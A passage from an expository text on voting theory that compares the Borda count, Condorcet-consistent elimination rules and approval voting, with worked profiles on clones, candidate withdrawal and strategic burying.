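- a share a of the voters rank A over B over C
- a share b rank C over A over B
- the rest, 1 − a − b, rank B over C over A

First suppose that each ranking has a third of the voters. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same profile, so if the group ranked A above B, by neutrality and anonymity it would also rank B above C. Renaming once more would put C above A, but no ranking can contain a cycle. The same reasoning rules out B above A, so A and B must tie.

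In the first two rankings, A is directly above B. By modified independence, voters can switch between these two rankings without affecting how the group ranks A against B. A and B therefore tie whenever a + b = 2/3, however the two-thirds divide. Positive responsiveness then puts A ahead when a + b is greater than 2/3 and B ahead when it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same answer. A gains one point on B from each voter in the first two groups and loses two points to B from each voter in the third, so A leads if

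(a + b) − 2(1 − a − b) > 0, which means a + b > 2/3

One voter who ranks B two places above A thus offsets two voters who rank A one place above B. The axioms together imply this, although none of them directly compares the intensity of different voters' preferences. In these three rankings, C lies between A and B exactly when B is above A, so Arrow's original condition and the modified one coincide. For other profiles, the proof splits any profile in which two items have equal Borda scores into simple profiles where symmetry forces a tie, then recombines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

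The theorem assumes a continuum of voters and applies to rules that produce a full ranking. Maskin leaves open how far it extends to a finite number of voters, and whether a similar result holds in general for rules that only pick a winner.

### When the number in between misleads

The intensity argument is about averages, so it can be badly wrong about individual voters. A voter with utilities of 10 for A, 9.9 for C and 9.8 for B ranks C between A and B but hardly cares which of those two wins. Another voter, with utilities of 10 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C, cares a lot but ranks A directly below B. The Borda count gives the first voter twice as much weight as the second when comparing A and B.

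Errors like these might balance out over many voters if the items were interchangeable, but items aren't interchangeable when two of them are near-copies. Suppose that in Profile 1, B and C are almost identical plans and A is quite different. The two voters who rank B over C over A have an item between B and A only because someone put a second version of B on the ballot. C's presence is no evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A, but it doubles their weight against the three voters who rank A over B over C, and B wins.

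Maskin answers that a group chooses its voting rule before it knows what the items will be. At that point nothing distinguishes one item from another, so exchangeability is reasonable. This defence is good if the choice of rule doesn't affect which items people later propose, but weaker if people know the rule and can nominate near-copies of their favourite. Maskin also shows that modified independence rules out one kind of spoiler, an item that changes the order of two others when some voters move it from the bottom of their rankings to the top. Such a move doesn't change the number of items between the other two. The condition doesn't rule out a spoiler that voters move to a position between them.

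Another difficulty is that gaps can differ in size along the ranking. Under exchangeability, the average gap with z in between equals the average gap with z below plus the average gap with z above, so it is twice the mean of those two. This matches the Borda count's two points against one. But the two smaller gaps need not be equal, and Maskin notes that the spectator cannot tell which is larger without knowing more about the distribution. In an election with ten candidates, a voter may love one and be almost indifferent among the other nine. The Borda count still gives eighth place the same lead over tenth as first has over third. A group that knew its members had such preferences would have reason to use a scoring rule with larger steps near the top.

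### Consistency against Condorcet winners

Consistency comes at a price. In 1978 Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that no rule can both satisfy it and elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Nine voters and three items are enough for a proof. Start with a group of six:

- 2 voters rank A over B over C
- 2 voters rank B over C over A
- 2 voters rank C over A over B

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 2. The rule must elect at least one of the three, and their positions in the cycle are symmetric, so we can name the items so that B is among the winners. In a second group, two voters rank B over A over C and one ranks A over B over C. B is the Condorcet winner in this group, so B must win alone. By consistency, B must also win alone when the groups merge. But among all nine voters, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so A is the Condorcet winner.

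The Borda count elects B, with 11 points to A's 10 and C's 6. A rule that always elects Condorcet winners must elect A, even if B won in both groups. Such a reversal is called the reinforcement paradox. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) find in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that with three candidates and at least eight voters, every such rule produces the paradox on some profile.

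The disagreement is about whether the first six voters should affect the result. Under the Borda count, they give every item 6 points and so have no influence, just as cycles have none in the second step of the proof of Young's theorem. A supporter of Condorcet's principle will reply that four of the six prefer A to B, and that their votes should count when choosing between those two. On this view, the six voters' support for B was only one way of resolving a deadlock, and there is little reason for the larger group to follow it. Without consistency, however, a candidate can win in every district and still lose when officials count all the ballots together.

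Supporters of Condorcet's principle can keep a form of consistency that applies to whole rankings. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with voters on the fewest pairs, summed over all voters, and puts the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. Chebotarev and Shamis list Young and Levenglick's characterization of this rule, which combines neutrality and consistency for rankings with a condition that neighbouring items in the chosen ranking follow the majority. In the example, the rule gives a tie between the three rankings held by the six voters, and B over A over C for the three voters. These results have no ranking in common, so consistency for rankings does not constrain the result when the groups are merged.

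Approval voting avoids the conflict if voters have dichotomous preferences and approve exactly the items they consider good. Voters who approve both or neither of two items are then indifferent between them, so the difference between the items' approval scores is their head-to-head margin. An item with the highest approval score therefore never loses a head-to-head comparison, and a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only approval winner.

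## When the winner is not the majority's choice

In Profile 1, three of the five voters rank A first, yet B wins under the Borda count by 7 points to 6. A's three supporters all rank B second, so each gives A only one point more than B. The other two voters rank B first and A last, so each gives B two points more than A.

How many first places does an item need to be safe? Suppose a share p of the n voters rank x first. On each of their ballots, x leads any given rival by at least one point. On every other ballot, x trails that rival by at most m − 1 points. Its overall lead is therefore at least

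pn − (1 − p)n(m − 1)

which is positive when p is greater than (m − 1)/m. With three items, x is certain to win if more than two thirds of the voters rank it first. With ten items it needs more than 90 percent. A smaller share may fail, because x's supporters might all put the same rival second while everyone else puts that rival first and x last. Profile 1 has this pattern, and A's 60 percent falls short of two thirds.

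### What the Borda count guarantees

A Condorcet winner can lose under the Borda count, but it always scores above the average, so it never comes last. The totals of all m items add up to nm(m − 1)/2, so the average total is n(m − 1)/2. An item's Borda score is the sum of the votes it gets in its m − 1 comparisons with the other items. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each comparison, which puts its total above the average. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each, so it scores below the average and never wins. It need not come last, though. In Profile 2 the average is 9, and A, the Condorcet loser, has 8 points while C has 7.

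Every other scoring rule elects a Condorcet loser on some profile, a theorem that Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, credit to Fishburn and Gehrlein in 1976. With three items, we can set first place at 1 point, last place at 0 and second place at some number s between them. The Borda count is the case s = 1/2. Now take s = 0.6 and 13 voters:

- 6 voters rank B over A over C
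- 6 voters rank C over A over B
- 1 voter ranks B over C over A

A loses to both B and C by 7 to 6, but it wins the election because its twelve second places give it 7.2 points, while B has 7 and C has 6.6. For any s above 1/2, A wins if the first two groups are large enough. When s is below 1/2, a Condorcet loser can win by coming first on slightly fewer than half of the ballots and last on the rest.

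A rule with s = 0.499 is safer on average than plurality, where s = 0, but it can still elect a Condorcet loser on profiles where plurality does not. Doi and Nakamura cite calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for 101 voters and three items. When a Condorcet loser exists, plurality elects it with probability 4.7 percent, the rule with s = 0.2 with probability 1.3 percent, and the rule with s = 0.4 with probability 0.1 percent. In Doi and Nakamura's terms, one rule dominates another if it elects a Condorcet loser only on profiles where the other does too, and on fewer of them. They prove that the Borda count dominates every other scoring rule and that no other scoring rule dominates any scoring rule. The 13 voters above illustrate this, since the rule with s = 0.6 elects A, whereas plurality elects B because nobody ranks A first.

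Protection against Condorcet losers is as far as scoring rules can go. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, give an example from Hervé Moulin with 17 voters:

- 6 voters rank A over B over C
- 4 voters rank B over A over C
- 4 voters rank B over C over A
- 3 voters rank C over A over B

A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 9 to 8 and C by 10 to 7. With s points for second place, A has 6 + 7s points and B has 8 + 6s. B's lead is 2 − s, which is positive for every s from 0 to 1, so every scoring rule elects B.

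### Using Borda scores to find the Condorcet winner

Borda totals are not enough to identify a Condorcet winner. If two voters rank A over B over C and one ranks B over C over A, the totals for A, B and C are 4, 4 and 1, and A is the Condorcet winner. If two rank B over A over C and one ranks A over C over B, the totals are again 4, 4 and 1, but B is the Condorcet winner.

Removing C and counting again distinguishes the two cases. Edward Nanson's rule of 1882 and Joseph Baldwin's rule of 1926 both work this way. Baldwin's rule removes the item with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among the remaining items, and repeats. Nanson's rule removes every item whose score is at or below the average in each round. If all the remaining items have equal scores, they tie under both rules. A Condorcet winner beats every remaining rival after any removal, so it scores above the average in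 every round and is never removed. In Profile 1 the average is 5, and both rules remove C, which has 2 points. A then beats B by 3 to 2.

Nanson's and Baldwin's rules can disagree if there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 5 voters rank A over C over B, 4 rank B over A over C, and 2 rank C over B over A. The Borda totals are 14 for A, 10 for B and 9 for C, with an average of 11. Nanson's rule removes B and C together, so A wins. Baldwin's rule removes only C, after which B beats A by 6 to 5.

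Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, study rules that use the current Borda scores in each round to decide which items to remove, always including those with the lowest score. They show that such a rule always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if it never removes an item with an above-average score. The condition is necessary because any item with an above-average score is the Condorcet winner in some profile with the same scores, up to a common multiple. Within this limit, Baldwin's rule removes the fewest items possible and Nanson's removes the most.

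Goto and Nakada also derive these rules from a modified version of Young's axioms. They keep neutrality and cancellation but weaken faithfulness, so that a sole voter's top item need only survive the first round. They apply consistency only to the items removed in the current round, not to the whole result. For example, if two groups would each remove exactly the same items, the merged group must remove those items too. A further axiom requires the rule to treat the survivors as if they had been the only items from the start. Together, these axioms imply that the rule removes the items at the bottom of the Borda order, up to a cutoff no higher than the average. The rule therefore elects Condorcet winners, even though none of the axioms is stated in terms of them.

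Adding one more axiom gives either Baldwin's rule or Nanson's. For Baldwin's, the axiom is that if two groups of voters would both remove some of the same items, the combined group removes exactly those items. For Nanson's, it is that an item that ties with every other item in pairwise comparisons must always be removed. A third rule, which removes only items with scores strictly below the average, has its own pair of axioms.

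The University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used elimination rules in elections. Goto and Nakada cite a historical account that says Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was so complicated.

### Three approval winners from the same rankings

Approval voting has neither of the Borda count's guarantees. In Profile 2, the voters can elect any of the three items without anyone casting an insincere ballot:

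| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone approves one item | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Everyone approves two items | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |
| The first four approve A, the next three approve B and C, the last two approve C | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |

A is the Condorcet loser and B is the Condorcet winner.

Brams and Sanver give a test for whether sincere ballots can elect an item x. Voters who rank x last approve only their favourite, and all other voters approve x and every item they prefer to it. These ballots give x its largest possible lead over every rival at once, so if x does not win with them, it cannot win with any sincere ballots. The table shows these ballots for A in the first row and for C in the third.

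The test also shows that a Condorcet winner x can always win. A majority prefers x to any rival y, and on the test ballots these voters all approve x but not y, so x finishes ahead of y. Among Moulin's 17 voters, the test ballots give A 13 approvals, B 8 and C 3, although every scoring rule elects B. The argument requires that voters be free to approve different numbers of items. Fishburn and Brams prove in *Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections* that approval voting is the only system without rankings that can always elect a Condorcet winner from sincere ballots.

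Sincere ballots can elect an item x unless, for some rival y, more voters rank y first and x last than prefer x to y. This is rare. If all rankings of three items are equally likely, about a sixth of the voters rank y first and x last, while about half prefer x to y. In a large electorate of this kind, sincere ballots can therefore almost certainly elect any of the three items.

### Indeterminacy or responsiveness

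The mathematicians Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, regard this freedom as a serious defect. In their example, six voters rank A over C over B, five rank B over C over A, and four rank C over B over A. A gets 6 approvals wherever the voters set their cutoffs, while B can get 5 to 9 and C can get 4 to 15. They conclude that every outcome is possible. The order A over C over B is an exception with exactly 15 voters, because C's score would have to lie strictly between 5 and 6, but it becomes possible if each group is doubled.

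Saari and Van Newenhizen call a voting system completely indeterminate if, on some profile, sincere voters can produce every possible strict ranking of the items by changing only how their ballots are scored. They prove that this is true of every system that gives voters a real choice among ways to score their ballots. Such systems include approval voting, and the Borda count if voters may leave items unranked and the scoring depends on how many they rank. Approval voting can produce any result even on some profiles where majorities rank every pair of items in line with a single order and plurality gives that order too. The conclusion still holds if the proportions of voters change slightly.

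Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, reply that the same property is a virtue. A ranking leaves out how much a voter likes each item, and the choice of cutoff lets some of that information affect the result. Suppose the five voters who rank A last in Profile 2 see little difference between B and C but strongly dislike A. They have good reason to approve both B and C, and A then loses. If they instead think their second choice is almost as bad as A, they may each approve only one item, and A can win. On this view, the result should be able to differ between the two cases because the voters' opinions differ, even though their rankings are the same.

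The theorems show only what can happen, which is not enough to support Saari and Van Newenhizen's claim that a Condorcet winner could win an approval election only by accident. With the random cutoffs described earlier, B wins Profile 2 outright about 86 percent of the time, while C wins outright in only 7 of the 512 combinations and A in 4. Electing A or C requires a pattern of cutoffs that favours one item, as when hardly anyone approves a second choice.

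Whether that pattern should count depends on what a cutoff means. If voters have firm views about which items are acceptable, two electorates with the same rankings but different cutoffs disagree, and a rule that treats them alike loses important information. If a voter would approve two items on Monday and one on Tuesday without any change of opinion, the charge of indeterminacy is fair. Cutoffs chosen for tactical reasons reflect what voters expect others to do.

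### When approval voting and majority rule agree

The dispute disappears when preferences are dichotomous, provided that everyone approves exactly the items they consider good. The difference between two items' approval scores is then their head-to-head margin, so a Condorcet winner always wins alone. Majority cycles are also impossible, because one item beats another only if its approval score is higher. Even when no item beats every rival, at least one loses to none, and approval voting elects exactly those items.

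Brams and Fishburn prove that when voters simply like or dislike each candidate, approval voting is the only system in which voters mark names without ranking them that can guarantee electing the Condorcet winner. Suppose that among 11 voters, one likes only A, five like only B, and five like both A and C. A is the Condorcet winner and has 6 approvals, while B and C have 5 each. Under plurality, the last five voters must choose between two candidates they like equally. If two of them vote for C, B wins with 5 votes to A's 4.

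Dichotomous preferences also offer a way around Arrow's theorem, since whether the group ranks x above y depends only on how voters compare those two. Maniquet and Mongin (2011), in *Some Aggregative Theory of Dichotomous Evaluations*, show that ranking the items by approval score is the only method that satisfies this independence condition, treats all voters alike and respects unanimity in a strong sense. This result requires that the group's ranking can have more than two levels. If it is also limited to two, only a dictatorship satisfies Arrow's conditions.

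### Saari's case for cancelling cycles

With full rankings, a defender of the Borda count has to explain why a Condorcet winner should ever lose. In later work, Saari answered by looking for groups of ballots that ought to cancel out. One is a pair of opposite rankings, such as A over B over C and C over B over A. Another is a cycle of three rankings, A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, which puts every item once in each position. The Borda count treats both groups as ties, while plurality does so only for the cycle and head-to-head majorities only for the opposite pair.

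In Profile 1, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats B and C by one vote each. B beats C by five. The nine voters in the earlier example on consistency have the same margins, and six of them form two complete cycles. If the cycles cancel, only the other three voters matter, and they prefer B to A by 2 to 1. On Saari's account, A is the Condorcet winner because of a component of the margins that reflects no preference for any item.

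Saari adds that head-to-head counts ignore the fact that each voter has a consistent ranking. The three rankings in a cycle produce majorities of 2 to 1 in every comparison. Three inconsistent voters would produce the same numbers if two preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third had the opposite preferences. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the cycle, but it does not clearly favour the Borda count, because Borda totals also depend only on the head-to-head numbers and so cannot distinguish the two groups either.

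The main reply, as in the dispute over consistency, is that a cycle is balanced only while all three items are being considered. Once C is removed, the cycle favours A over B. Goto and Nakada use the same effect to prove that no elimination rule of the kind they study satisfies Young's consistency. They start with six voters who give A and B equal Borda totals, with C last. Every such rule removes C and then elects A by 4 votes to 2. They then add twelve voters whose rankings form a cycle in the opposite direction. A and B still have equal totals and C is still last, but when C is removed, B now beats A by 10 votes to 8.

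So it matters whether C is a serious option. When all three items have substantial support, we can reasonably say that a symmetric group has expressed no preference among them. In Profile 1, however, all five voters prefer B to C, so C cannot win under any sensible rule. The majority then has a strong case that opinions about C should not reverse its choice between A and B. Anyone defending B has to argue that C's position reveals how strongly the voters feel, which cancelling cycles does not establish by itself.

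### Majority rule and broad acceptability

The case for A in Profile 1 is that three people want it and two want B, and each person's wish should count equally. The case for B is that everybody ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank A last. Under approval voting, A has 3 approvals and B has 2 from the voters who rank it first, so B can win only if at least two of the three voters who prefer A also approve B. More generally, if a majority of voters rank an item first and approve it, a rival can win only if part of that majority approves the rival too. Under the Borda count, voters who rank A over B over C give B a point whether or not they find it acceptable. Approval voting therefore gives better evidence that a compromise has the majority's consent.

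It can also carry compromise further than the Borda count would. Suppose three voters choose among four items:

- 1 voter ranks A over B over D over C
- 1 voter ranks B over C over D over A
- 1 voter ranks C over A over D over B

Each voter approves everything except their last choice. D wins with 3 approvals to 2 for each of the others, although it loses every head-to-head comparison by 2 to 1. The Borda count puts D last, with 3 points to 5 for each of the others. Two of the three voters would replace D with A, but two would then replace A with C, and two would replace C with B. If "acceptable" means something like "I can live with this", D is the only item that nobody needs to object to. This is a strong argument for choosing D when flatmates are deciding where to live, but a weaker one when an electorate is choosing between political programmes.

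Critics worry that these methods can elect bland winners. Brams (1988), in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, addresses this criticism and points out that approval voting tends to keep out a relatively extreme candidate who is the favourite of a plurality. Both descriptions can fit the same election. In Profile 2, B is the compromise candidate and A is the favourite of the largest faction, but a majority prefers B to A. Replacing a plurality winner with a broadly acceptable one can therefore bring a group closer to majority rule.

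Brams and Sanver go further and argue that acceptability should take precedence over electing Condorcet or Borda winners. They even defend electing some Condorcet losers. In one of their examples, three of seven voters rank A first, and the other four all rank A last but have four different favourites. If everyone approves only their favourite, A wins with 3 approvals to 1 for each of the others. B would beat any rival head to head, but the voters have not rallied behind B, and Brams and Sanver consider A arguably the more acceptable choice. This argument holds only if the four voters really reject everything except their favourites. If each of them was just hoping that the others would compromise first, A wins because they failed to coordinate, and four of the seven voters get the item they like least.

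If the committee in Profile 1 splits the same way every year, majority rule gives the same three members their first choice each time and the other two their last. A rule that sometimes elects B keeps the minority from getting its last choice every year. But the majority can usually change the committee's rules too, and it may soon drop a rule that regularly overrides it.

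## What happens when items are added or removed

In Profile 1, the Borda winner depends on whether C is on the ballot. Without C, three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. When C is added, every voter ranks it just below B. Nobody changes their mind about A and B, but B now wins by 7 points to 6.

This happens because C is ranked between B and A on two ballots, which doubles B's lead over A on each from one point to two. On the other three ballots, C is ranked below both, so the gap between A and B doesn't change.

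### How a newcomer changes a Borda lead

A new item z gives every other item one more point for each voter who ranks that item above z. Voters who rank z above both A and B, or below both, leave the gap between those two unchanged. Therefore:

change in B's lead over A = number of voters who rank B over z over A − number who rank A over z over B

New candidates can change the Borda winner even if they aren't copies of existing ones. Suppose eleven voters sit at positions 0 to 10 on a left–right scale and rank candidates by how close they are. A stands at 5.25 and B at 6.25, so A wins by 6 points to 5. Two more candidates, C and D, then enter at 8.25 and 10.25. The voter at 7 ranks C below B but above A, the voter at 8 does the same with D, and no voter ranks either newcomer below A but above B. B therefore gains two points on A and wins by 22 to 21. Under plurality, C and D would take three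 of B's five votes and leave A further ahead.

### Clones

Clones are items that stand next to one another in every voter's ranking, as B and C do in Profile 1. Suppose that w of the n voters prefer B to A, and that q clones enter, all of them just below B on every ballot. B then leads A by q + 1 points on w ballots and trails by one point on the rest:

B's lead over A = w(q + 1) − (n − w)

Each clone adds w points to the lead. In Profile 1, w is 2 and n is 5, so the lead is 2q − 1:

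| Clones of B | A's total | B's total | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Under the Borda count, if w of n voters prefer B to A and every voter ranks q clones of B just below B, then B beats A when w/n is greater than 1/(q + 2). One clone is enough if more than a third of the voters prefer B, and three are enough if more than a fifth do. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), A beats B by 62 to 38, but after one clone of B enters, B wins by 138 to 124. Even a candidate with one supporter among 100 voters would win with 99 clones. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko show in *Cloning in Elections* (2014) that enough clones can make an item tie with or beat every rival, however many there are, if at least one voter prefers the item to each rival.

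Plurality has the opposite problem, because clones split the vote. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all preferred Michelle to Tideman, Michelle would have won a two-way race by 23 to 13. Under the Borda count, the trick would have failed if the two girls' supporters all ranked Tideman last, because he would have had 26 points and the girls 82 between them, so one of them would have won. A voter trying to manipulate a Borda count would instead nominate a candidate similar to their own favourite.

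Tideman calls a rule independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether some member of its group of clones wins, or which item outside the group wins. Neither plurality nor the Borda count is independent of clones. Instant-runoff voting is, because when a clone drops out, its votes pass to the remaining clones.

The Borda boost depends on voters agreeing about which clone is better. In Profile 1, B wins alone only because all five voters rank B above C. If one of them swapped the two, A and B would tie with 6 points each, and if two did, A would win with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4. In general, if voters split evenly over the order of the clones, each extra clone adds n/2 points to every clone's score and gives a rival one point from each voter who prefers it to the group. Adding evenly ordered clones therefore helps only against rivals that the original item beats head to head.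 Elkind and colleagues prove a version of this for an even number of voters: copying an item can guarantee it a win, however voters order the copies, only if it beats every higher-scoring rival head to head.

A careful manipulator would avoid this difficulty by copying an inferior item instead. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank A over B over C over D, and one ranks D over B over C over A. A wins with 9 points to B's 8. If three versions of C take its place in each ranking, B wins by 16 to 15 however the voters order those versions, even though three of the four voters still prefer A to B.

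### Nominating clones on purpose

A's supporters can respond by adding clones too. If q clones stand just below B on every ballot and p clones stand just below A, B leads A by q + 1 points on each ballot that prefers B and trails by p + 1 on the others. In Profile 1, with one clone on each side, A leads by 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2 points, so the majority wins again. If B's side then adds two more clones, B wins again. The result therefore depends on how many clones each side nominates, which gives an advantage to the side that can nominate them more easily.

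How serious this is depends on who controls the list. It is difficult to recruit someone to run as a slightly worse version of another candidate, although Nauru's elections have had such buffer candidates. When members of a group vote on plans that they also propose, creating a new version may require changing only one detail. Fixing the list before choosing the rule would remove most of the opportunity. So would merging near-identical proposals before the vote, but someone must then decide which proposals count as near-identical.

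*The Borda count and agenda manipulation* (Dummett, 1998) argues that there is little reason to fear people adding items strategically. But Dummett does see a defect in the Borda count: it treats every step in a ranking as the same distance, which penalises an item for being unlike the others. He proposes two ways to vary the distances according to how dissimilar the rankings suggest the items are. These often, but not always, undo the effect of adding a clone, and he questions whether undoing it completely is desirable.

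Maskin's modified independence condition allows the number of items a voter ranks between A and B to count as evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. When nominators can add near-copies that rank between A and B, that number depends more on what they nominate than on how strongly voters prefer one to the other.

### When an item drops out

Removing an item subtracts the points that adding it would contribute, so a withdrawal can also change the result. *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives* (Kamwa and Merlin, 2015) gives an extreme example with 102 voters and four items. The Borda totals are 159 for A, 156 for D, 150 for C and 147 for B. If B, the last-placed item, drops out, the totals become 116 for C, 103 for D and 87 for A, which reverses the order of the remaining three. The same reversal happens under every other scoring rule.

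Other scoring rules allow many more such inconsistencies. Four items form eleven sets of two or more, and a group could vote on each set separately. Saari (1985), in *The Optimal Ranking Method is the Borda Count*, proves that for most choices of points, including plurality on every set, any eleven rankings, one per set, can all result from a single profile. For example, plurality can rank the four items A, B, C, D, but rank every set of three in the reverse order and every pair in the original order.

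The Borda count excludes some of these patterns, such as a Condorcet winner coming last in the full set. Saari proves that any pattern of rankings possible under the Borda count is also possible under every other choice of scoring rules, each of which also allows some patterns that the Borda count does not. With six candidates, plurality allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many patterns as the Borda count, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Voting paradoxes*, adapted from Saari's work.

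Counting possible patterns does not tell us how often they occur. Kamwa and Merlin calculate probabilities for a large electorate in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking of four candidates. One candidate then drops out, and the same voters rank the other three:

| Result after one candidate drops out | Borda count | Plurality | 2-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three keep their order | 78.0% | 58.9% | 47.5% |
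| The other three reverse their order | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| The winner stays first, if a loser drops out | 89.8% | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| The winner falls to last, if a loser drops out | 0.8% | 3.7% | 7.0% |

The Borda count keeps the order at least as often as any other scoring rule, but about one withdrawal in ten by a losing candidate still changes the Borda winner. The figure is lowest, at about 3 percent, when the runner-up withdraws, and rises to 14 percent when the last-placed candidate does. Complete reversals are rare. Fishburn's *Paradoxes of voting* (1974) reports simulations with a similar result, in which the most extreme forms of several voting paradoxes hardly ever occurred.

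These probabilities apply when candidates drop out for reasons unrelated to the count. They also assume that voters' rankings have no common structure, which makes large groups of clones extremely unlikely. The Borda count can therefore be the most stable scoring rule against random withdrawals and still be easy to influence by deliberately nominating extra candidates.

### Approval voting with fixed standards

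An item's approval score is the number of voters who approve it. If each voter has a fixed standard and approves every item that meets it, adding an item doesn't change any other item's score. The new item therefore wins outright, ties with the previous winners, or loses to them. For the same reason, removing a losing item doesn't change the winners.

Fixed standards also prevent clones from splitting the vote. If Charlotte's 11 supporters would have approved Michelle in a two-way race, they still approve her when Charlotte runs, and Michelle keeps her 23 approvals. Tideman considers the special case of perfect clones, between which every voter is indifferent. He expects anyone who approves one of them to approve them all, so the number of perfect clones doesn't affect whether they are among the winners. (It can affect a random tie-break, since a group with more members gets more chances.)

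But voters with fixed standards may have to give up their influence. If A and B are the only items, a voter who finds both acceptable approves both, even if they clearly prefer A, and their ballot has no effect on the result. To help A, the voter must raise their standard for this election, then lower it again if a much worse item enters.

### When voters move their cutoffs

Weber describes a voter who does this. With no information about how others will vote, the voter treats every close race between two items as equally likely. The voter then does best by approving the items that are better than the average of those on offer. Adding an item changes the average, so it may change which of the other items the voter approves.

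Suppose the voters in Profile 1 value the items as follows:

| Voters | A | B | C | Average without C | Average with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 voters | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Without C, the first three voters approve only A and the other two approve only B, so A wins by 3 to 2. When C enters, the first three lower their cutoff and approve B as well. B then wins by 5 to 3, and C gets no approvals. If every voter had approved anything worth at least 6, B would have won by 5 to 3 with or without C, even though three of the five voters prefer A.

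A good newcomer can do the opposite and take approvals away from other items. Suppose Charlotte's supporters would have approved Michelle in a two-way race, but approve only Charlotte once she runs. If everyone else also approves only their favourite, the result is again 13, 12 and 11, and Tideman wins. Tideman uses this case to show that approval voting is not generally independent of clones.

One experiment gives indirect evidence on whether real voters adjust in these ways. In 1985 The Institute of Management Sciences sent its members an experimental approval ballot along with their official plurality ballot. *An experiment in approval voting* (Fishburn and Little, 1988) found that how members distributed their approvals roughly matched theoretical analyses of which ballots have the most effect. The most effective ballot depends on the other candidates, so members may have been adjusting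 their cutoffs, but fixed standards could also have happened to produce similar ballots. Comparing the same voters' ballots with and without one of the candidates would distinguish the two explanations.

Research on judgement outside elections gives another reason to doubt that voters apply fixed standards. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) cites a study by Radbruch and Schiprowski in which evaluators assessed candidates assigned to them more or less at random. Evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better. Researchers have reported similar contrast effects in other settings, including speed dating and criminal sentencing. These studies don't show how large the effect is on an approval ballot, where a voter only has to decide whether to approve each item.

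Fioravanti and Terzopoulou build such an effect into a mathematical model of approval voting. Voters see the items one at a time and approve an item only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have seen so far. In their example, two voters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, they approve only that item, and B wins by 3 to 2. If everyone sees A first, the three who prefer B approve both, and A wins by 5 to 3.

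The model concerns the order in which a fixed list of items is presented, and it assumes the bias instead of measuring it. But it also implies that adding an item can change the other items' totals. A voter who sees a new favourite first will approve nothing after it, including items they would have approved without the new item on the list.

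## How voters can gain by voting strategically

A voter who can roughly predict how the others will vote can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in papers published in 1973 and 1975, that almost every rule on rankings has this weakness. Their theorem covers rules that always elect exactly one item, which requires a fixed way to break ties. If at least three items can win and no voter is a dictator, then on some profile a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The Borda count, plurality and instant-runoff voting all meet these conditions.

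The theorem does not apply directly to approval ballots, because they aren't rankings. If everyone had to approve exactly two items, the rule would be 2-approval and the theorem would apply. But when voters choose how many items to approve, several sincere ballots can fit the same ranking, so it is unclear which would count as false. Gibbard also proved more broadly that, under the same conditions and with ballots of any kind, some voters have no ballot that is best whatever the others do. For example, suppose a voter ranks A over B over C. If the other votes leave A and B tied with C far behind, the voter should approve only A. If they leave B and C tied with A far behind, the voter should approve both A and B.

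Neither theorem shows how often such chances arise or how hard they are to find. The broader theorem also does not imply that approval voters will do better with insincere ballots. Both theorems assume that voters may have any preferences, which is not true if preferences are dichotomous.

### Burying a rival under the Borda count

In Profile 1, three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If two of A's supporters bury B by voting A over C over B, B loses two points and C gains two. A then wins with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4.

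If all three bury B, the totals are 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. A still wins, but B's two supporters can now respond by voting C over B over A, which raises C's total to 7, above A's 6. They prefer C to A, so they gain, even though all five voters prefer B to C.

Burying is more dangerous in Profile 2, where four voters rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over B over A:

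| A-supporters who bury B | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 7 | B |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 | B |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | C |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 11 | C |

A's supporters can't make A win, however they vote. A already gets the maximum from them and nothing from anyone else. B and C share the other 19 points, so one of the two always has at least 10. If all four bury B, they elect C with 11 points, the result they like least.

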